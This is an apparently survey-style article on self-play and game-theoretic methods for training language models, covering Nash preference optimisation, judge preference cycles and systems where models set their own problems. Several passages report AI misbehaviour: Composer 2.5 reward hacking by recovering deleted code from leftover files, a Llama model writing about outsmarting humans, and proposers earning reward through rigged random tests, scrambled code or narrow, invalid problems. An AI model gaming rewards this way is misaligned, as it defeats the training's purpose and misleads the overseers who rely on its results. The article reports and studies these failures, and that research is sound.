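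SPPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, brings the idea to language models. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the chance P that the judge prefers an answer to the old model's answers, and trains the new model towards

log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) = (P − ½) / β

where β now sets how cautious the update is. With β = 0.5, an answer that wins 70% of the time should become about 1.5 times as likely, and one that wins 30% of the time should fall to two thirds of its old probability. An answer that wins half the time stays where it is. A follow-up called INPO adds a penalty for leaving the original model behind. Another, ONPO, has a better guarantee: a hundred times as many rounds cuts its maximum distance from equilibrium to a hundredth, where the standard method's falls only to a tenth.

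Researchers have since changed the game. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to more than two players, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes it sequential, with one player moving first. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) searches for an equilibrium when the model answers instead of during training. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies preference games to image generators. According to the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), these methods are harder to optimise because training has to find an equilibrium between two players, whereas ordinary training only has to increase a score.

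### Preferences that go round in a circle

The main argument for accepting that drawback is that preferences may be non-transitive. For example, a judge might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time.

A reward model can't represent this cycle. Each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so if the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, all three get the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, when the true rate is 70% or 30%. If the data contain a few extra comparisons between A and B, A gets a slightly higher score. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would then produce a model that always writes A, and a model that always writes C would beat it 70% of the time.

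Repeated best response does no better, because the versions cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. They go from A to C to B and back to A, and each beats its predecessor 70% of the time.

If a model writes A, B and C each a third of the time, no rival choosing among those answers can beat it more than half the time. Against a rival that always writes A, it wins ⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 30% + ⅓ × 70% = 50% of comparisons. It also wins 50% against a rival that always writes B or always writes C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

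The reward used by Swamy and colleagues pushes the model towards this balance. If the model currently writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then A wins 52% of comparisons against the model's own answers, B wins 44% and C wins 54%. The rarest answer, C, gets the highest reward because it beats the most common one, A. Large training steps can still overshoot the balance and set the model cycling through the answers again. In a test with three options in a circle, their method came very close to the equilibrium mixture, while the reward-model version typically ended up choosing a single option.

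Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture is desirable when people's preferences are divided. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have different preferences. A tiny change in the groups' sizes makes a policy trained against a reward model switch entirely from one answer to another, while the equilibrium mixture hardly changes.

But a model that always writes A also wins exactly half its comparisons with the even mixture. The mixture has an advantage only against a rival that can study the model and adapt. A person who asks a question once gets one answer and is not competing with the model. Noam Brown's doubt about the usefulness of equilibrium play applies here too.

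### How often cycles occur

The evidence that human judges have non-transitive preferences is mostly theoretical. Munos and colleagues say that whether individuals have them is a long-standing research topic, and give no rate. Groups can produce cycles even if every member is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

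If three people rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, for random rankings by five or more people, the chance of a cycle stays above some fixed level however many people take part. Real people don't rank answers at random, and cycles are rarer when people agree about which answer is best. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if all three preferences are equally strong, consistent people can't produce a cycle stronger than 67%. The 70% cycle above would need some judges who contradict themselves.

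Researchers have measured how often model judges contradict themselves by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that chose at random between each pair would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

| Judge | Share of triples that form a cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
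| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |

The lowest figure, 639 cycles among 82,160 triples, comes from *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested a judging model on political science material by comparing 80 responses with one another. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used the varied instructions of AlpacaEval, a common benchmark. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to random, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases such as favouring answers in a certain position.

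The rates are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and definitions differ. *TrustJudge* (2025), for instance, also counts a judge as inconsistent if it rates A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that 85–90% of violations come from ties. Cycles are also more common among answers of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest, at 8.5%, when all three competing models were about equally good.

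*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that, in nearly every case, independent noise around a single ranking could not explain the models' choices. A reward model would handle such noise well. Seven open models compared 50 items many times on each of four tasks, with the wording and order varied to rule out simple biases. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model's choices formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

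Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses different ones for different answers. Such a mixture often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking, although one ranking was enough for some models on some tasks. The mixture doesn't necessarily reflect diverse values. One model needed nearly five rankings to account for its comparisons of the populations of American cities, where only one order is correct. A preference game that used this model as its judge would reproduce its mistakes.

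Cycles can also vanish when results are averaged. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. This is less reassuring for training a model than for ranking models, because the rewards in a preference game come from comparisons on individual prompts, where the cycles remain. Before training, a developer can have the judge compare sets of three of the model's own answers, pair by pair and in both orders, and check how far the cycle rate falls below 25%, the rate expected from random verdicts.

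It remains unclear whether handling cycles improves language models. Tsai and colleagues tested Direct Nash Optimization, a method designed for non-transitive preferences. In their main run, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. But the practical version departs from the theory in several places, and Tsai and colleagues did not test how it handles cycles. Llama's average answer also grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters, and a second model's answers became more than five times as long, as would be expected if the models were partly exploiting the judge's biases.

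## Having the model set its own problems

The limits on SPIN and preference games don't apply when a verifier can check the answers, but developers then run short of problems because people take time to write them. Several research groups have therefore had models write the problems as well as solve them.

In the basic loop, a proposer writes a problem and a solver attempts it several times. A verifier, such as a Python interpreter, marks each attempt right or wrong, and the share of correct attempts is the problem's solve rate. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer usually earns reward for problems the solver gets right sometimes but not always. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and as the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems to earn the same reward.

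### Absolute Zero: puzzles about short programs

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built every problem from three parts: a Python program, an input and the program's output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns an input of 3 into 7. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the 3 and has to predict the 7. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the 7 and has to find an input that produces it. In an induction task, it gets several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program.

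Python can check all three. For abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs, so any input that gives the right output counts. For induction, it also tests the solver's program on examples that the solver didn't see, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

The same model sets the problems and solves them. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output, so the model never has to supply the answer. Python also checks that the program runs without errors and returns something, doesn't use certain packages that could harm the system, and gives the same output when run twice. For induction, the model takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description for it. The whole collection of problems grew from a single program that returns its input unchanged. To keep the problems varied, the prompt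 includes a few of the model's earlier ones and an instruction to write something different.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the fraction of attempts the solver gets right, except that it is 0 if every attempt fails. A problem the solver gets right a quarter of the time therefore earns the proposer 0.75. The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses half a point for a wrong one. Either role loses a full point for a badly formatted response.

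Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the general version and Coder, which specialised in programming. They tested the models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The table also includes Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained from the general version on 57,000 prepared mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Training problems | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
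|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-set | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 prepared | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-set | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The mathematics scores rose most, although the training contained only code puzzles. Comparable models trained on prepared programming problems gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. When both methods started from the same general version of Qwen, training on self-set problems gave slightly worse results than training on the 57,000 prepared ones. Zhao and colleagues report that their best model beat the best one trained on prepared problems by 1.8 points overall, but those two models had different starting points.

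Some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer questions, which a model fresh from pretraining does poorly. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the general model scored 46.7 overall, almost the same as Absolute Zero. Whether this kind of training creates new abilities or brings out existing ones is a separate question.

Larger models gained more. Coder models improved by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting model, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from prepared problems.

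The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning. In one case it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say they saw several. They did not establish what caused these passages or whether the reasoning affected the model's behaviour, and the reward covered only code puzzles. They conclude that such training still needs human oversight, even if people no longer write the problems.

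### R-Zero: using agreement in place of a verifier

A Python interpreter can't mark an answer to a mathematics question written in words unless someone supplies the correct answer. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead treated the solver's most common answer as correct. They started with two copies of the same model, a solver and a proposer (which they call the challenger), and trained them in turn.

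The proposer trains first, for five steps, while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|

A question's score is 1 if half the answers agree, 0.4 if eight out of ten agree and 0 if they all do. To penalize repetition, the system then groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the score of every question in it. If 32 questions in a batch of 128 are near copies, each loses 0.25.

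The proposer now stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the system keeps the questions on which three to seven answers agree, recording the most common answer as correct. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the recorded one. This is called a self-consistency reward because theSolver is rewarded for agreeing with its own earlier answers, whether or not they are true.

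Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half by citing work showing that a solver's room for improvement on a question is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. But in R-Zero, p measures how much the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose five of the ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The question earns full reward, and the solver then learns to answer 12, even if the correct answer is 15.

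R-Zero worked for a while. Over three rounds, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points, from 42.58 to 49.07. Huang and colleagues also report a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning, but their results table shows a gain of 4.81, from 26.34 to 31.15. Training the same model on mathematics problems with human-provided answers raised its mathematics average to 48.99, so R-Zero did about as well without those answers. Training with R-Zero first and then on the problems with human-provided answers raised the average to as much as 51.34.

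The recorded answers became less reliable as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, 79% of the recorded answers were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set of questions but only 47% on the third, which confirms that the questions had become harder. A second check, using Google's Gemini, put the accuracy of the recorded answers at 71%, 56% and 49% for the same rounds and 42% for a fourth. So by the third round, between a third and a half of the answers used for training were probably wrong.

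In the fourth round, the model's mathematics score fell to 46.52. Wrong answers are an obvious possible cause, but Huang and colleagues found no level of accuracy at which the decline always began. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse when about 71% of its recorded answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output loses variety and reinforces its own biases, also contributed.

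Using one network to both set and solve the problems made the decline faster. Gemini marked 63% of the network's recorded answers as correct in the first round and 33% in the third, and the network's mathematics score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one network, but Python supplies the answers, so overconfidence can't cause a wrong answer to be recorded as correct.

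Other systems also use consensus. SeRL, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), starts from a small set of existing problems, generates more and rewards answers that agree. Problems in words can sometimes be marked without consensus. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem in words, as a mathematical model and as code that calls optimisation software. The solver sees only the words and has to reconstruct the other two. The software can solve the proposer's mathematical version, but it can't check whether the words describe the same problem.

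### Planting and repairing bugs in real software

Absolute Zero and R-Zero draw their problems from what the model already knows, whereas Self-play SWE-RL draws them from existing software. Wei and colleagues trained this system to plant and repair bugs, starting from a version of Code World Model, Meta's open 32-billion-parameter model, that had not yet gone through its reinforcement learning stage. For each project, the model received the source code with the software it depends on installed, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

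The model first explores the project and works out how to run its tests. It then plants a bug, either by deleting substantial pieces of code or by undoing improvements recorded in the project's history. The rest of the project has to keep running. Finally, it deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.

Suppose the project handles dates, and the model removes the code for leap years along with the test that covers them. The same model, now acting as solver, receives the damaged project and the missing test, and has to write code that passes. It gets no description of the bug in English, so the test is its only specification. Wei and colleagues tried having the model write bug reports, but the reports copied the tests, made little sense or were all alike.

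Before the solver sees a bug, the system checks that it is real:

- Enough tests pass on the original code.
- Enough of those tests fail once the bug is in place.
- Weakening the tests hides some of the failures.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug. The system restores one file at a time, and at least one failing test must then pass.

A bug that fails any check scores −1. For each valid bug, the solver gets several attempts, typically eight. Before marking each attempt, the system restores the original tests, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, which would contain the original code. The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

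When the solver fails to repair a bug, its failed attempt becomes a new problem, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. The system leaves the failed changes in place, and the solver starts again from there. These bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while working, whereas the planted bugs are mostly missing code. The system stops after one repeat because later repeats are more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

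The reward for planting the bug is 1 − 1.8s if the solve rate s is strictly between 0 and 1, and −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The table compares this reward with those in the other two systems, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty. For R-Zero, the first column is the share of answers that agree.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
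|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Cannot occur | −0.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

On paper, Self-play SWE-RL favours bugs that the model can hardly ever fix. In practice, the system has only eight attempts to judge by. If the model can fix a bug with probability p, the average reward works out as

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail. For a bug that the model can fix 5% of the time, all eight fail in about two thirds of cases, and the average reward is −0.28. The average is 0.37 for a bug it can fix 25% of the time and 0.09 for one it can fix half the time. The average reward is highest for bugs that the model can fix roughly a quarter of the time.

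The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 issues that are more complex. Both benchmarks describe the issues in English, but the model's training problems had no English descriptions. The model trained on human-prepared problems used the same software projects, with written descriptions and ready-made tests, and scored lower throughout training. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead's persistence is better evidence of a real difference than its size at any one point in training.

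These results took 512 high-end graphics processors and about 2.5 billion tokens of training. Wei and colleagues could not continue training much further because it became unstable and the model started to produce gibberish. Their results show that self-set problems can beat prepared ones over a run of this length, but not that the improvement would continue.

### Where the gain comes from

Wei and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the system removed or changed. One version only repaired bugs, using a fixed set collected from early self-play runs, and did worse than full self-play. Another only planted bugs, which made it worse at fixing them. A third earned reward for any bug that passed the checks, regardless of difficulty, and did almost as well as the full system.

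The instructions mattered more than the reward for difficulty. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. Deleting larger pieces of code worked better, and combining deletions with changes from the project's history worked best.

This suggests the gain comes mainly from a continuing supply of new, valid and varied problems based on real code, and only slightly from matching their difficulty to the solver. The repair-only result is harder to interpret because the problems stopped changing and the model also had no practice at planting bugs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Wei and colleagues think planting bugs is itself instructive, since the model has to find out what the code does and which tests cover it.

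Rewarding difficulty might add so little for several reasons. Eight attempts give a noisy estimate of how often the model can fix a bug, and bugs of quite different difficulty earn similar rewards on average. By the formula above, a bug the model can fix 20% of the time earns an average of 0.34, and one it can fix 35% of the time earns 0.31. Wei and colleagues add that problems of the wrong difficulty waste some of the solver's training time but do no harm. Also, because one network plays both roles, the proposer changes as the solver learns, even without a reward for difficulty.

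The results in Absolute Zero fit this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems and merely prompted it to write them, the general version of Qwen scored 45.4 instead of 46.8, keeping most of its 7-point gain. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they removed either the induction tasks or the earlier problems included in the prompt to encourage variety.

R-Zero appears to be an exception. With an untrained proposer, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.01 in mathematics, compared with 49.93 for the full system. But R-Zero's proposer is a separate network, so it doesn't change unless it is trained. The proposer's reward also includes a penalty for repetition, and when Huang and colleagues removed only that penalty, the score fell to 45.76, nearly as low as with an untrained proposer. Much of the benefit of training the proposer may therefore have come from the variety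 of its problems, and less from their difficulty. The benefit was smaller for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 52.10 with an untrained proposer and 53.72 with a trained one.

### Rewarding problems for what they teach

Solve rate is also a poor guide to a problem's value because a problem can be suitably hard and still teach little, as in Noam Brown's multiplication example. A proposer can therefore earn its reward without helping the solver.

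*CompassPlay* (2026) introduces a reward based on gradients. A problem's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. The proposer earns more reward the more closely a new problem's gradient aligns with the gradient from a set of reference problems. Even a problem of the right difficulty earns little if training on it would not also help with the reference problems.

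This approach requires reference problems, which for programming came from an outside collection with known solutions. The model proposing problems can also copy the reference problems. When its prompt included their source material, it learned to reproduce that material until the researchers added a reward for novelty.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, also used gradients, but without reference problems. Their experiment is the closest counterpart in language modelling to AlphaGo Zero's start from random moves. It trains two networks from random weights, without any natural text. One, the generator, writes programs in a tiny programming language with eight instructions. Running a program produces a sequence of bytes, the small numbers computers use to store text, images and sound. The other, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the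 ones before it.

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. This fails because a program can make its output as unpredictable as it likes by adding random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. They chose the following reward after trying several others on a small scale:

r = |⟨g, Pδ⟩|

Here g is the gradient from the new sequence, and δ is the change in the learner's weights over the second half of its training so far. P scales each weight by the size of the step that training would take, and the brackets measure how closely the two directions agree. The reward is low for sequences the learner has mastered, which produce almost no gradient, and for random bytes, whose gradient has little to do with what it has been learning. The reward is high for sequences that extend patterns the learner has begun to pick up.

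By round 512 of training, the generator had written programs that produced quadratic and cubic sequences, as well as the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. It had not been told to look for these patterns. A search of 164 million randomly written programs found none of them.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA, none of which it had trained on. On each, its prediction error L fell with the amount of computing C, roughly according to

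L = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more computing can't lower. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing cut the part of the error above the floor by about a quarter. Published results for models trained directly on text correspond to cuts of 10–20%. That doesn't make self-play the better way to learn text, because the floor is higher for a model that has never seen any. Training on randomly written programs improved predictions much more slowly. Training on artificial grammars designed by people worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

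Self-play also sped up later training. A learner that had been through it needed 320 million tokens of ordinary audio data to finish training, while one that started from random weights needed 496 million. The difference in their errors had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play.

The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, over a thousand times fewer than the model that plants and repairs bugs. The researchers also used text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, so the process still relied partly on natural data. They do not expect the process to replace such data. A model can learn general patterns such as repetition and nesting from programs, but it needs data about the world to learn facts about it.

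### Generated problems in a released model

At least one company has used a similar method in a product. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained the model it released in May 2026. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on. Cursor used 25 times as many generated tasks as it had for the previous version.

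One type of task Cursor uses to train Composer resembles those in Self-play SWE-RL. An AI agent removes a feature from a real project while keeping the rest working, and Composer has to rebuild the feature so that the tests pass. Cursor does not say whether Composer is the agent that removes the features, or whether that agent is rewarded for doing so. The method may therefore be ordinary generation of training problems rather than self-play in the strict sense.

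The large number of generated tasks led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In one task, Composer found a leftover file from a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered the definition line of a deleted function. In another, it worked backwards from compiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor caught both cases with AI monitoring tools.

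As in the games, nobody had specified these strategies, but here they defeated the purpose of the exercise. Go has no stored winning move for a program to find, whereas a deletion task starts from a project that used to contain the answer, so the model can use any remaining copy instead of solving the problem. Wei and colleagues removed one such copy by deleting the version history, but Cursor's examples show that copies can remain in many other places.

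## How a problem-setter can earn its reward without teaching anything

Just as Composer's shortcuts let a solver earn reward without solving the problem, a proposer can earn reward without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix to their work on software bugs that a sufficiently capable proposer could always do this. In Go, a player can't fix the result in advance, so when one player improves, the other has to improve too. But a proposer writes the problems the solver has to solve, and with enough freedom it can write ones that earn it the highest available reward while the solver learns nothing.

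### The solve rate a proposer aims for

In Self-play SWE-RL, the proposer earns the most on average from bugs that the solver has roughly a one-in-four chance of repairing. This follows from the reward for a valid bug, which is 1 − 1.8s when a share s of the solver's eight attempts succeed, or −0.8 when none do.

The average value of s is p, so without the special rule for eight failures the average reward would be 1 − 1.8p. When all eight attempts fail, that formula would pay 1, but the actual reward is −0.8, which is 1.8 lower. This happens with probability (1 − p)⁸. The average reward is therefore

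R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The average reward peaks where its slope, −1.8 + 14.4(1 − p)⁷, equals zero. That requires (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, which gives p ≈ 0.26 and an average reward of 0.37.

Changing the penalty from 0.8 to another value α doesn't move the peak, because the average reward becomes 1 − (1 + α)(p + (1 − p)⁸), and p + (1 − p)⁸ is smallest at the same p whatever the value of α. Absolute Zero's reward is the case α = 0, so it has the same peak for the same number of attempts. More attempts would make rare successes easier to detect and move the peak to a lower p, about 6% with 64 attempts.

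A 26% solve rate is a sensible target if the problems are worth learning from, but the formula doesn't depend on whether they are.

### Two ways to keep the solver there

One way is to make the outcome random. Suppose the proposer writes a test that passes 26% of the time, whatever code the solver submits. The proposer then earns an average of 0.37 per bug indefinitely. The solver earns +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, so it averages −0.48 and can't do better. Its rewards still vary between attempts, so training keeps changing the model, but chance determines those changes.

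Requiring a test to give the same result every time would not close this loophole. The test could turn the text of the solver's code into a number that looks random, and pass the code only if the number falls in the lowest 26% of the range. The same code would always get the same result, but different attempts would pass or fail effectively at random. The test could make an exception for the original code, which has to pass. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the cause. The solver could spoil the scheme by failing on purpose, but that would lower its own reward.

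The other way works even when the proposer has much less freedom, so it also threatens systems such as Absolute Zero. The proposer sticks to one narrow kind of problem and makes it longer as the solver improves. Wei and colleagues use long multiplication as their example, as Noam Brown did. However good the solver becomes, some number of digits will bring it back to the solve rate the proposer is rewarded for. Chaining problems together has the same effect. If the solver gets a certain kind of question right 64% of the time, it will get three in a row right about 26% of the time. The proposer can keep the success rate near 26% by chaining six questions when the solver reaches 80%, and thirteen when it reaches 90%. The solver learns something about that kind of question at first, but eventually stops improving and never practises anything else.

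More self-play should bring the players of a two-player zero-sum game closer to an equilibrium that protects them against any opponent, but it may lead a proposer that writes problems for a solver towards a strategy that earns reward without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting self-play. They would base the problems on a large and varied body of real code or documents, and keep the proposer's behaviour close to what its original instructions produce. The proposer could still learn to write valid problems and roughly judge their difficulty, but training would stop before it settled on a narrow strategy.

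They add that a proposer unaware of its own training setup might never devise the best strategies, even if it were superintelligent. This is somewhat reassuring about scrambled code and rigged tests, which take planning, but less so about narrow problems, which reinforcement learning can reach in small steps. If slightly longer or vaguer problems earn slightly more reward, training will favour them even if the model has no plan.

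### What proposers do in long runs

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed such a drift over about 200 rounds of training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one, and the solver made eight attempts at it. The proposer earned 1 − s for each theorem it wrote, or nothing if the solver never proved the theorem or if it was among the easiest 30% in the batch. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each theorem for relevance and clarity, and the training procedure multiplied the reward by that score.

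When the researchers removed the Guide, the proposer turned to long statements of the form "A or B or C". These rose to more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Adding clauses can change a theorem's difficulty without adding much mathematics, just as adding digits can make a multiplication problem harder. The solver had more provable theorems to train on than before but made less progress on the targets.

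The drift did less damage than one might expect. Extrapolating from the training curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Freezing the proposer prevents the drift but hurts the solver more than the drift does. Even the version without the Guide did better than one with an untrained proposer, whose theorems the solver soon mastered.

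Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem made a bigger difference than the Guide. When the researchers removed both, the proposer still produced plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The solver's training can also undermine the proposer. With one widely used type of reinforcement learning, the solver's attempts at a problem became almost identical, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward for either outcome, so it had nothing to learn from.

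R-Zero has no proof checker, and over time its problems came to resemble both strategies that Wei and colleagues describe. A question with a missing condition or a contradiction has no correct answer, so the solver's answers vary. R-Zero's reward counts this disagreement as difficulty, much as a random test would produce a suitable solve rate. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that rewarding medium difficulty often has this effect, and it withholds the reward from badly formed problems.

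In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by running R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base and having an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 questions from each round. It judged 76.5% valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where the solver's answers partly agree, and in the fifth round this selection lowered the valid share further, to 27.6%.

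To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, the researchers trained the model twice from the same starting point, once on 1,273 questions of which 507 were invalid, and once with those 507 repaired. Before training, the model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training raised the average to 49.91 with the repaired questions but only to 46.54 with the originals, so the invalid questions eliminated nearly all of the gain.

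The questions also became narrower. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing wording, so it missed much of this narrowing. It split the most common type into 22 groups, each small enough to receive only a small penalty. The model's mathematics score peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth, more than 11 points below where it had started.

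### Rewarding new problems

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies another gap in R-Zero's penalty. The penalty compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can return to old questions in a later round without being penalized. GPT-4o judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions early in training to be equivalent to one of the most similar earlier questions, and 84% later on. Old questions can keep earning reward because the solver masters them slowly. Even in the paper's improved system, five rounds of training raised the solver's accuracy on first-round questions only from 47.5% to 60.5%.

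The R-Diverse system stores the questions that pass R-Zero's agreement filter and penalises new ones that resemble them. So that the comparison doesn't depend on wording, a separate model translates each question into a short Python function that would solve it, with neutral names in place of details such as apples. A second model turns each function into a list of numbers, and the system compares the lists. It should then treat a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles as nearly the same problem. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them.

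Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score from 42.58 to 52.59, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9. The share of repeated questions fell slightly, from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory of past questions lowered R-Diverse's score to 49.62, and keeping the memory but comparing questions by their wording lowered it to 50.50.

Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *OCNR*, also attribute the decline to the proposer returning to familiar problems. They train a detector on the solver's internal representations of problems it has already practised, and penalise the proposer when the detector flags a new problem as familiar. They report that this prevents the decline in mathematics and coding.

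An outside comparison found much smaller benefits from both methods. *Questioning the Questions* ran R-Zero, OCNR and R-Diverse for five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, and their best rounds scored 49.10, 49.57 and 49.82 respectively. On a second model, OCNR did slightly worse than R-Zero. The comparison comes from researchers with a competing method, and using each system's best round hides any later decline, which OCNR and R-Diverse were designed to prevent. The results suggest that the two methods do more to preserve early gains than to add to them.

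The competing method, R-Quest, discourages invalid questions as well as repetition. Before self-play, the solver learns from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol to reject invalid questions. During self-play, the proposer gets a negative reward for any question that most of the solver's attempts reject. To discourage repetition, an untrained copy of the model compares each question with eight others from the batch, and a single match cancels the reward. If a fraction f of the batch is of the same type as a question, that question passes with probability about (1 − f)⁸, which is 43% when f is 10% and 6% when f is 30%.

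R-Quest scored 51.64 in the five-round comparison. Over ten rounds, it stayed above R-Zero's best score throughout and peaked at 51.92 in the last. Removing the validity check made its score collapse late in the run, while removing the repetition check led to a gentler decline that stayed above the starting level. Valid questions therefore mattered more for lasting improvement than new ones. Making the repetition check stricter, with sixteen comparisons instead of eight, produced more varied questions but lower scores, possibly because it also discouraged harder versions of familiar problems.

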